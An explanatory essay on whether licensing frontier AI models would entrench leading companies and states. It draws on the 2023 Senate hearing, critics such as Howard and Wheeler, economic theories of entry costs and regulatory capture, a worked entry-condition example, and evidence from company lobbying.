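# Does licensing frontier AI entrench leading companies and leading states?

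## The objection and where it came from

A licensing rule for artificial intelligence (AI) makes it unlawful to build or release certain AI models without a public authority's permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the United States Senate to consider such a rule in May 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed the idea shortly afterwards. Supporters want an authority to examine a dangerous model before the public can use it, because a fine or a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

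The objection is that licensing protects companies that already have a licence. Economists call companies established in a market incumbents and companies trying to get in entrants. If entrants need a licence to compete and incumbents already have one, the rule may keep rivals away from OpenAI and Google in a way that their products alone could not. Extended across borders, it might do the same for the United States and the few other countries whose companies train the most capable models. This is called entrenchment, a lasting advantage that a rule gives to those who already lead, beyond what they would have kept without it. Leading AI companies have money, chips and data that no licensing law gave them, so a critic has to show that the licence adds to the advantage they already have.

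### Licences and the other ways to regulate a frontier model

Licensing proposals mostly aim at frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Developers can't easily tell from either definition, before training starts, whether the law applies to them. The usual substitute is a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule takes effect. The paper gives 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. It cites simplicity as an advantage of such a threshold and notes that anyone who can pay for that much computation can also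 pay for compliance. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up will bring smaller developers under the licence.

Licensing requires a developer to stop and wait for the authority's approval, while similar policies let it proceed if the authority does nothing. Under a registration rule, the developer tells the government what it is building. Under a transparency duty, it publishes or reports certain facts, such as safety test results. Liability lets people sue after harm has occurred, and a supervisory authority with ordinary enforcement powers fines a company after a breach. Under licensing, delay and official discretion therefore become burdens in themselves, and they are heaviest for a company that has no other product to sell while it waits.

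It also matters which activity needs a licence. A deployment licence covers release, much as a drug company may test a medicine but may not sell it without approval. A development licence covers training itself. Anderljung and colleagues thought deployment licences alone might be inadequate, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use it heavily in-house without releasing it. They found precedents for licensing development, including the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it. The choice makes a large difference to a start-up, which can build and test its model before applying for a deployment licence but must persuade the regulator, and presumably its investors, to back a development licence before it has any results to show.

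Open-weight models fit badly with either kind. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them; writers in 2023 mostly called such models "open source". A company that offers its model as an online service can withdraw it or add a safeguard later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open models can be an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back the dangerous ones until developers could demonstrate safe deployment. Much of the dispute over licensing has been about that suggestion, because open models are also the cheapest way for a newcomer to start.

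### The hearing of 16 May 2023

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Under questioning, he no longer offered registration as an alternative. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. When Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, Altman agreed.

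He was less definite about which models should need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he would prefer to define the capabilities that make a licence necessary. He offered two offhand: the ability to manipulate what people believe or do, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for models that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), not for the models of 2023.

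Altman himself raised part of the objection at the same hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman named two. American companies would slow down while China or someone else moved faster, and smaller companies would face a burden that OpenAI could handle but they could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the rules should leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, though these would also have some rules to follow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry who also favoured licensing, then called the danger by its usual name, regulatory capture, which means steering a regulator or its rules towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. He described an agency that looks busy, achieves little, and requires so much paperwork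 that only large companies survive.

Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, worried about rules that help big companies get bigger. He also worried that companies would outmaneuver a new agency if it lacked money and scientific staff.

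Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether concentration in the industry was dangerous. Altman saw both benefits and danger. He said that few companies would be able to train true frontier models, because of the resources required, and that a small number would be easier to monitor closely. His point about resources was fair. But a regulator that finds a small industry easier to supervise has a reason to keep it small, and nothing in Altman's outline would have prevented that.

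The established companies also disagreed with one another. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she resisted Graham when he pressed her to endorse an agency. IBM sold AI to businesses and had less at stake at the frontier, so self-interest would also predict its position. Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before the hearing, according to *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023).

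### The "no moat" memo

People who suspected Altman's motives could point to an internal Google memo that SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, had published twelve days before the hearing. The memo appears in full in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. Sernau thought that neither company had a moat, the investor Warren Buffett's metaphor for whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's business. Hobbyists and university groups had improved Meta's LLaMA model within weeks of its weights leaking in March 2023. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. In one comparison, people preferred a model that cost $100 to train over ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half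 the time.

The memo is poor evidence that companies might want to use the law to keep out rivals when technology cannot, though anyone who read it and then watched the hearing could easily infer this. It gives one Google employee's opinion, which the newsletter's editors said they did not share, while the testimony came from OpenAI. Sernau also did not recommend seeking regulation. He wanted Google to publish more of its own models.

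Sernau's technical claim was also narrower than the slogan. Most of the cheap models he described began from weights that Meta had paid to train, so they were evidence that adapting a good model cost little, but much weaker evidence about the cost of making one. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to research suggesting that training a small model on a larger one's answers doesn't give it the larger model's capabilities. Sernau and Altman disagreed about how much protection from competitors the leading companies already had. If Sernau was right that they had little in 2023, a licence could have given them a great deal. If Altman was right that cost alone would keep the frontier to a handful of companies, a licence limited to the frontier would add less.

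### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework of principles for a future bill. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) lists the framework's goals, beginning with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The senators wanted licensing to cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023).

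The Blumenthal-Hawley framework went further than Altman had. It covered GPT-4, which was OpenAI's current product and exactly the sort of model he had told Hirono did not need a licence. It also covered facial-recognition software, whose makers may be nowhere near the frontier. A licensing proposal that starts with a few very large companies can expand to smaller ones in four months, before anyone has drafted a bill. It is harder to tell how heavy the duty would have been, because Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) refers to companies having to register with the oversight body, which blurs registration and licensing as Altman's written statement did.

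Hawley had now endorsed the kind of agency he distrusted in May, but the framework also included a private right of action, which would allow the lawsuits he wanted. It combined domestic permits with export controls and sanctions to keep AI technology from adversary nations.

### Two early statements of the case against

The first long argument against licensing was a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, began it as a hostile review of their white paper and published it on 10 July 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to make such a model "safe" is therefore to deny people direct access to it and let them use a restricted service instead.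 But those who hold the full model can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead over everyone else grows. Howard argues that licensing makes this worse, because an entrant must ask permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and because the power to grant permission gives people a reason to try to capture the licensing board.

Unlike an ordinary complaint about competition, the essay argues that licensing would weaken society's defences against dangerous uses of AI. Howard expects dangerous people to get the models anyway, by theft, bribery or blackmail, or by spending the $100 million or so that GPT-4 may have cost to train. Law-abiding people would be left without full access, including security researchers and biologists who might have found and countered the threats. He would instead regulate uses, require disclosure when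 someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and hold those who cause harm liable. He concedes that the stakes depend on how far AI advances. If progress stalls, licensing would bring some capture of a valuable market, which he says society could live with. He fears what licensing would do if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is also the case in which others want it.

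Howard can look inconsistent, since he holds both that nobody can control the spread of models and that control will concentrate them in a few hands. He reconciles these claims by arguing that models will leak despite controls, but to the rich and the unscrupulous first. Two other steps in his argument are weaker. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, which does not address the point Anderljung and colleagues make about theft and internal use before release. Also, much of the imbalance he describes comes from companies keeping their weights private, as OpenAI was already doing with no licence in force. He can fairly blame licensing only for the part that would remain after open developers had been free to catch up. In July 2023 he judged the best open models to be level with second-tier commercial ones and behind GPT-4.

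The other early statement came from Tom Wheeler, who from 2013 to 2017 chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which issues more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a licence first of all an act of exclusion, and traces licensing back to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands. Broadcast licences once carried duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler writes that the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and that the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Exclusive use of the airwaves gave licence holders economic power, which they turned into political power and used to improve their terms.

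Wheeler ran the system and is describing decades of practice, so his testimony deserves more weight than a prediction. But a spectrum licence has to exclude other stations, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. An authority could license every AI developer who passes a test, as happens with drivers. Wheeler himself notes that AI models are not scarce in the way that airwaves are. His account of how duties decay therefore applies to AI more easily than his account of how licences shut out competitors.

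Wheeler also argues that freely available open models leave a huge hole in any licensing scheme, as pirate stations do in radio. This weakens his complaint about exclusion, because a licence that competitors can ignore does not protect its holder very well. But a government that noticed the hole would be tempted to require licences for open models too, which would make the complaint stronger than before. Wheeler says Altman had two-thirds of the right idea. Wheeler would keep the safety standards and the expert agency, apply both to all AI providers, and drop the licence.

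### What the proponents had already conceded

The advocates had already acknowledged the risk that both critics raised. Anderljung and colleagues had written that licensing developers could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. They listed regulatory capture as a continuing risk, because the expertise a regulator needs is mostly inside the companies it regulates, and added that even a regulator with enough expertise can end up strengthening incumbents. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seem inadequate, and thought that requiring it for 2023 models could be excessive.

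They also proposed safeguards: subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to act against abuse of market dominance, a waiting period before officials may move between the regulator and the companies, and a role for academics and civil society in writing the rules. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Howard held this against the paper. It can equally make the concession more credible, since people at the companies that stood to gain were admitting that the gain was possible. The proposed safeguards still leave open how large the effect would be, and whether a legislature would adopt them along with the licence.

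### Four claims inside one objection

People who say that licensing entrenches the leaders may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Critics may mean that incumbents want licensing for their own gain. The evidence on motive is what companies asked for and what they opposed, from the 2023 testimony to the 2026 proposals. Impressions from the hearing are weaker evidence. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus, who was not an ally, vouched for the sincerity of Altman's fears. But a company can profit from a rule that its chief executive sincerely believes in. Even if the motive were selfish, the rule could still be a good one.

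People who raise this objection may mean that permits reduce the number of new companies entering a market, whether or not anyone intended that. This claim can be tested without evidence of motive, by measuring the cost of compliance, the wait for a permit, and the number of new companies in licensed industries compared with similar unlicensed ones. For AI, the comparison has to account for companies that the price of computing power would have kept out anyway.

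Another claim is that regulators may start out independent and drift towards the incumbents over the years, as Wheeler says happened with broadcasting and as Hawley believes has happened for a century. A licensing regime that is fair to entrants at first could therefore become unfair to them twenty years later. Economists have models of why regulators drift, but only long histories can show how often they do.

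The last claim is that international permits would freeze the present ranking of states. Altman's written statement asked policymakers to consider licensing on a global scale. At the hearing he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a precedent, and he suggested that control of the chip supply would let the United States set standards that other countries would need to join. Anderljung and colleagues imagined leading countries subsidising access to AI for developing ones in return for help against proliferation, as has happened with nuclear technology. Whether such bargains narrow the gap between states or preserve it has to be judged from the record of earlier treaties and export controls. Studies of competition between companies cannot settle the question, because a system could treat every start-up in California fairly and still leave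 a developer in Nairobi or Jakarta without a permit or chips.

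## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory is mainly relevant to two of these claims: that permits reduce the number of companies entering a market, and that regulators gradually come to favour the companies they regulate. Even an honest regulator can keep companies out, because permits take money and time to get and no applicant can be sure of getting one.

### What a permit costs a newcomer

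A developer has to write safety documentation, hire lawyers and pay for outside tests whether its model earns ten million dollars or ten billion. These are fixed costs, meaning they do not grow with sales, so they take a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warn in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that a heavier compliance burden can therefore entrench monopolies.

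Delay costs money even when approval is certain. A frontier model loses value while awaiting approval because competitors keep releasing better ones, and the developer keeps paying staff and renting chips. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) cites Robert Gerwig's finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay.

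A deployment licence also creates a risk of refusal, since the developer pays for training first and loses that money if the authority says no. A company with several models can absorb one refusal, but a start-up with only one may not survive it, and its investors know this before they put any money in.

All of this fits into a simple condition. A developer that wants to make money will enter the market if

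p·V·e^(−rd) > K + F

Here p is the chance of approval, V is what the model would be worth if the developer could release it at once, r is the rate at which that value decays, and d is the delay. K is the cost of training and F is the fixed cost of compliance. The term e^(−rd) is the share of the value that remains after the delay. The left side is what the developer can expect to earn, and the right side is what it has to spend. If no licence were required, the condition would be V > K.

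In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, a smaller developer spends 100 on training a model worth 130, and a larger one spends 2,000 on a model worth 2,600. Each has a 95 per cent chance of approval and pays 20 for compliance. Both models lose value at a rate of 60 per cent a year and wait one month, so rd is 0.05. The smaller developer stays out because it can expect a return of about 117.5 on costs of 120, while the larger enters because it can expect about 2,350 on costs of 2,020.

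| In millions of dollars | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a licence (V − K) | 30 | 600 |
| Loss from the risk of refusal | 6.5 | 130 |
| Loss from delay | 6.0 | 120.5 |
| Compliance cost (F) | 20 | 20 |
| Expected profit with a licence | −2.5 | 329.5 |

Delay and the risk of refusal reduce value by the same share for both developers, a little under 10 per cent. But compliance adds 20 per cent to the smaller developer's training bill and only 1 per cent to the larger one's. With these figures, a developer needs a training budget of about 114 to break even, so developers with smaller budgets stay out.

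A delay of six months instead of one would stop the larger developer too, because its expected return would fall to about 1,830, well below its costs. The advantage would then go to whichever company already has an approved model on sale, whatever its size.

If the law exempts the smaller developer altogether, its return goes back to 130, which exceeds its cost of 100, so it enters the market. It would also enter if the law waived only the compliance cost, because its return would be 117.5. But an exemption can also discourage start-ups from growing enough to challenge the leaders. If it covers training budgets of up to 120, a developer at that limit makes a profit of 36. Above the limit it needs a licence, and it would have to spend about 320 on training to make the same profit again.

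If a licence were required for development, a developer that was refused one would not have to pay for training. On the same figures, the smaller developer would then enter, with an expected profit of about 2.5, unless the lack of test results reduced its chance of approval to below about 85 per cent.

The example assumes that both developers would earn 30 per cent on their training budget if no licence were required, and that they face the same delay, chance of approval and compliance costs. A real authority might ask more of a larger model, which would narrow the gap. The example also assumes that neither developer minds risk for its own sake, though a start-up's backers may, and that the value of each model does not depend on who else is in the market.

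### Raising rivals' costs

That last assumption leaves out the incumbent's possible gain. If the smaller developer stays out, the larger one will probably sell more or charge more, so a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens and compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up, hoping to recover the money later. The predator loses money faster than its victim because it sells more. A company that raises its competitors' costs instead can increase its own price immediately, because they reduce their output, and it gains even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals and cost the dominant company almost nothing.

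Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant company supplies whatever demand the fringe does not meet. When the fringe's costs go up, it supplies less and the price rises. The dominant company gains if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $4 to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, and buyers and fringe companies respond equally strongly to a change in price. The price then rises by $2, so the dominant company gains as long as the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost. If buyers would stop buying at any higher price, the price cannot rise and the dominant company gains nothing.

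Oliver Williamson argued that an industry-wide wage contract in mining hurt small, labour-intensive companies more than large, capital-intensive ones. AI licensing could likewise hurt small developers more, since applications take staff time and the largest developers spend heavily on chips.

However, the model fits a licence imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that early theory about this strategy concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A licence fee or a one-off safety test is a fixed cost. A company that has already paid it has no reason to charge more, so it helps the leader only by driving some competitors out or stopping them from starting. A continuing duty, such as monitoring every user's requests, would be closer to Salop and Scheffman's model.

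They also concluded that a strategy that raises cost and price may increase total welfare if it also raises demand, but must reduce it otherwise. Licensing might well raise demand if customers trusted licensed models more. Their measure of welfare counts only buyers' and sellers' gains, so it leaves out the bystanders whom a dangerous model might harm. Protecting those bystanders is most of the case for licensing frontier AI.

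### Why rules drift towards incumbents

Stigler argued that an industry may prefer regulation to government money because the money would attract newcomers who would share it. American quotas on imported oil cost the public at least $5 billion a year. A cash payment of about half that would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will use it to control entry. He wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...".

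The reasoning is that a consumer loses too little from each protective rule to have a reason to study it, while a company stands to gain a great deal and so learns the details, lobbies, and contributes to campaigns. Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but people have associated him with the idea ever since.

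Stigler's evidence was mixed. His best evidence was that railways used weight limits to hold back trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where railway hauls were longer and trucks therefore competed less with railways. His evidence on licensing itself was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation sooner where its members were numerous and lived in cities, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one, but saw significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research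 behind it.

Parts of Stigler's article count against the entrenchment objection. He observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out its oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 per cent. On this reasoning, lawmakers would tend to treat small AI developers leniently, whatever the leading companies wanted. Stigler also expected organised customers to resist a licence that would raise their costs, and he found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. Businesses that buy access to AI models are well placed to resist in the same way.

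Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) extended Stigler's idea into a model in which a regulator seeks political support from both producers, who want higher profits, and consumers, who want lower prices. The regulator lets the price rise until a further increase would lose as much support from consumers as it gained from producers. The price therefore settles between the competitive level and the level a monopolist would choose. Applied to AI, the model predicts that a licence will give incumbents some protection, with the amount depending on how effectively start-ups, open-source developers and business customers complain.

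Peltzman argued in ProMarket (2021) that capture theory explains how regulation operates much better than how it begins. Industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they resisted the labour reforms of the New Deal and the safety and environmental rules of the 1970s. But once an agency exists, they learn to deal with it and play a prominent part in what it does. They defend the arrangement because a new one would make that knowledge worthless. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, blocked a plan for more competition in trucking and rail because truckers and their union had frightened members of Congress. He revived it as president a few years later, when inflation was high and failing railways were costing the government billions.

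If Peltzman is right, Altman's request for licensing matters less than critics suppose, because the industry would gain influence over a licensing agency even if every AI company had fought its creation.

Peltzman also thought that capture theory fitted trucking and occupational licences better than safety and environmental rules, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Yet American drug-testing requirements and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 burdened small companies more than large ones, and many smaller banks closed or sold up. So even a safety regulator that no company controls can favour large companies, through fixed costs alone. Frontier AI licensing may be easier to capture than most safety regulation, because it would apply to a handful of companies that want similar things, while environmental rules cover many industries with different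 interests.

Honest and self-interested supporters can want the same rule. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists object to drinking, and bootleggers sell illegal alcohol while the bars are shut. Yandle, who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised as a government economist to find industry representatives afraid that he would succeed in removing costly rules. He also came to think that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they leave fewer chances for mistakes, are easy to enforce and look fair. Uniformity adds to newcomers' difficulties because a requirement that is the same for every company is a fixed cost.

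In AI, the researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and the leading developers would be the bootleggers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes roughly this charge against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treating his stated concerns about safety as a means of regulatory capture. But Yandle called his own theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It is more useful for predicting how long a rule will last than for judging whether the rule is good, because a rule with two sets of defenders is hard to repeal. Yandle thought that new technology could break up such alliances, as microwave and satellite links had weakened AT&T's telephone monopoly. AI changes quickly enough that an alliance in favour of licensing might not last for decades.

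### Concentration without a licence

The economics of frontier AI favour companies that are already large, even without licensing. Training a frontier model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, so a company's average cost falls as it sells more. Shortages of chips, data and skilled staff add to the advantage. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models are smaller and chips are easier to find.

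Amodei argued along similar lines in August 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he conceded AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers put more resources into them. He thought open-weight models help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic would very likely hold a licence under any regime. But Vipra and Korinek, who had no company to defend, had reached much the same view three years earlier.

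Licensing could still add to the concentration, and Vipra and Korinek think compliance costs can do so. They want regulators to keep the market contestable, so that a newcomer with a better or cheaper product can enter even if only a few companies survive at any one time.

The entry condition suggests that slow or unpredictable licensing decisions would deter frontier developers more than paperwork would. For the developer that spends 2,000 on training, compliance costs only 20, while delay and the risk of refusal together cost about 250. If its model were worth 2,200 instead of 2,600, it would make a profit of 200 without the licensing requirement. With the requirement, it would stay out, because the total cost of about 270 would exceed that profit.

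Scale can also be an argument for licensing. If a few companies are going to dominate anyway, competition will not discipline them, and Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to treat them like public utilities. A licence could then set conditions on safety, prices and service quality. These would restrain incumbents, provided that the regulator could resist the industry influence that Stigler and Peltzman described.

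### Licences as certificates

A licence might even help newcomers by assuring buyers of their quality. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains that when buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer a price based on average quality, so owners of good cars withdraw them and average quality falls. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract this. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that a minimum quality standard can make such a market work better, though not in every case.

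A hospital choosing an AI model has a problem like the car buyer's. It cannot easily test a model for rare failures, so it may buy from Google because it knows the name. Official approval would give an unknown developer some of the trust that Google has built over decades. In the worked example, the smaller developer would enter if approval raised the value of its model only slightly, from 130 to 133.

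However, this argument supports certificates, which can be voluntary. Buyers would get the same information, and a developer without a certificate could still sell to anyone willing to take the risk. The case for compulsory licensing has to rest on harm to people outside the sale, such as the victims of a biological weapon, and Akerlof's model covers only buyers and sellers. A pass mark may also leave much of the famous company's advantage intact, since customers can still prefer the familiar name among approved models. Leland also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard may set it too high, because its members gain when there are fewer of them. Companies the regulator already knows may also get approval more easily. In Daniel Carpenter's model of drug approval, this can happen even if the industry has not captured the regulator.

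### Fewer competitors and the race to the frontier

Some people see reduced competition as an advantage of licensing. Companies that fear losing a race may skimp on safety, and having fewer competitors might ease that pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it would mind that as much as a disaster.

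When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. With enmity at 1 and μ smaller than the number of teams, n, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/n. If μ is 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Adding teams also makes disaster more likely when every team knows every other's capability.

But more competitors can make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With enmity at one half and μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 56 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 72 per cent for five. With μ at 5, where skill counts for much more than cutting corners, the chance is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Whether fewer competitors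 are safer depends on how much a real developer gains by skipping precautions and how much it knows about its rivals, and neither is easy to measure.

The teams in this model also choose their own level of safety, which a licence is supposed to change. An authority that enforced a high minimum would reduce the danger even with all five teams still in the race. If it only cut the number of teams from five to two, the chance of disaster would still be even under the first set of figures. The racing argument therefore gives the most support to an odd kind of licence, one that excludes companies without making the remaining ones much safer.

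Vipra and Korinek thought that concentration could have opposing effects. Companies with few rivals might feel less hurried, but monopoly profits could also pay for more powerful models sooner, and richer companies could put more pressure on regulators. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, goes further and argues that competition is itself a safeguard. In Zhang's view, rivalry among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources of information, can reduce misinformation, bias and harmful content, and licensing would needlessly damage this rivalry. This is plausible where users want accurate answers and can compare them, but competition doesn't protect against someone who wants to build a weapon, because that person will look for the model that refuses least.

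Advocates of licensing can't fully maintain both that it slows the race by removing competitors and that scale alone already decides who can compete. If scale alone decides, a licence removes nobody and does not slow the race. If a licence does remove competitors, the critics are right that it entrenches those that remain, and the dispute is then about whether the added safety justifies the entrenchment.

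### The size of the effect and the market without a licence

Theory predicts the direction of the effect for a company close to break-even, but not how many such companies there are or how large their costs would be. In the worked example, a compliance cost of 17 instead of 20 would let the smaller developer enter the market.

It is even harder to know what the market would have looked like without licensing. Chip costs might have left the same three or four companies at the frontier, or cheap open-weight models might have kept more companies competing. The government might also have relied on lawsuits or rushed through a ban after an accident, and either can be harder for small companies to survive than a permit requirement. Decisions not to start a company usually leave no record, so researchers can only estimate how many there were.

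## What AI companies asked for and lobbied for

If the leading AI companies want licensing because it would keep rivals out, their private lobbying should match their public requests, and both should favour the rules that small developers would find hardest to meet. Letters, position papers and testimony allow a partial check. They can show what a company stood to gain and whether legislators gave it what it wanted, but not whether an executive believes his own warnings or what the rule would do to the market.

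### Requests and lobbying from 2022 to 2025

Before Altman asked senators for a licence, OpenAI was already lobbying to make the European Union's AI Act, which was much closer to adoption, less strict. Billy Perrigo obtained its lobbying papers from the European Commission and described them in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). EU legislators were considering whether to class general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their makers a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported this approach.

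Perrigo also reported that Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applies a model to a high-risk task, rather than on whoever builds it. Companies that apply models are often much smaller than those that build them, so this is some evidence that large developers wanted others to bear the burden of regulation. But there is also a reasonable argument for this arrangement, because a hospital, for example, knows what it uses a model for, and the model's maker may not. Since several companies were pushing for lighter duties, it is impossible to tell how much of the change OpenAI caused.

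In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It was not licensing, because developers would not have needed permission to release a model, and it covered only models so expensive to train that nearly every start-up was exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned the frontier developer xAI, supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

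Self-interest would lead the largest developers to resist a rule that burdens only them, because it does not protect them. Their resistance is therefore hard to explain if incumbents welcome all regulation, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they welcome rules that protect them. Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled mixed feelings about the bill. He had feared that a law written before the risks were clear would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that mattered little could take up nearly all the compliance effort.

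By May 2025 Altman opposed the licensing he had proposed two years earlier. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI, and he asked for a single, light federal framework. Politics in Washington had also moved against licensing since Donald Trump's return to office. A company with a fixed plan to use licensing as a legal barrier to competitors would not have argued against it. But the reversal is also hard to reconcile with a firm belief that the most powerful models need a licence, since models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2023.

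### What policy experts feared in 2024

People who studied AI policy at the time usually feared that companies would get too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

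Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which each channel of influence came up. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 of the 17, and advocacy, such as direct lobbying, in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, where companies influence research through funding and other ties, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that policymakers depend on. Seven described officials deferring to high-status people in the industry, and seven described companies influencing the media.

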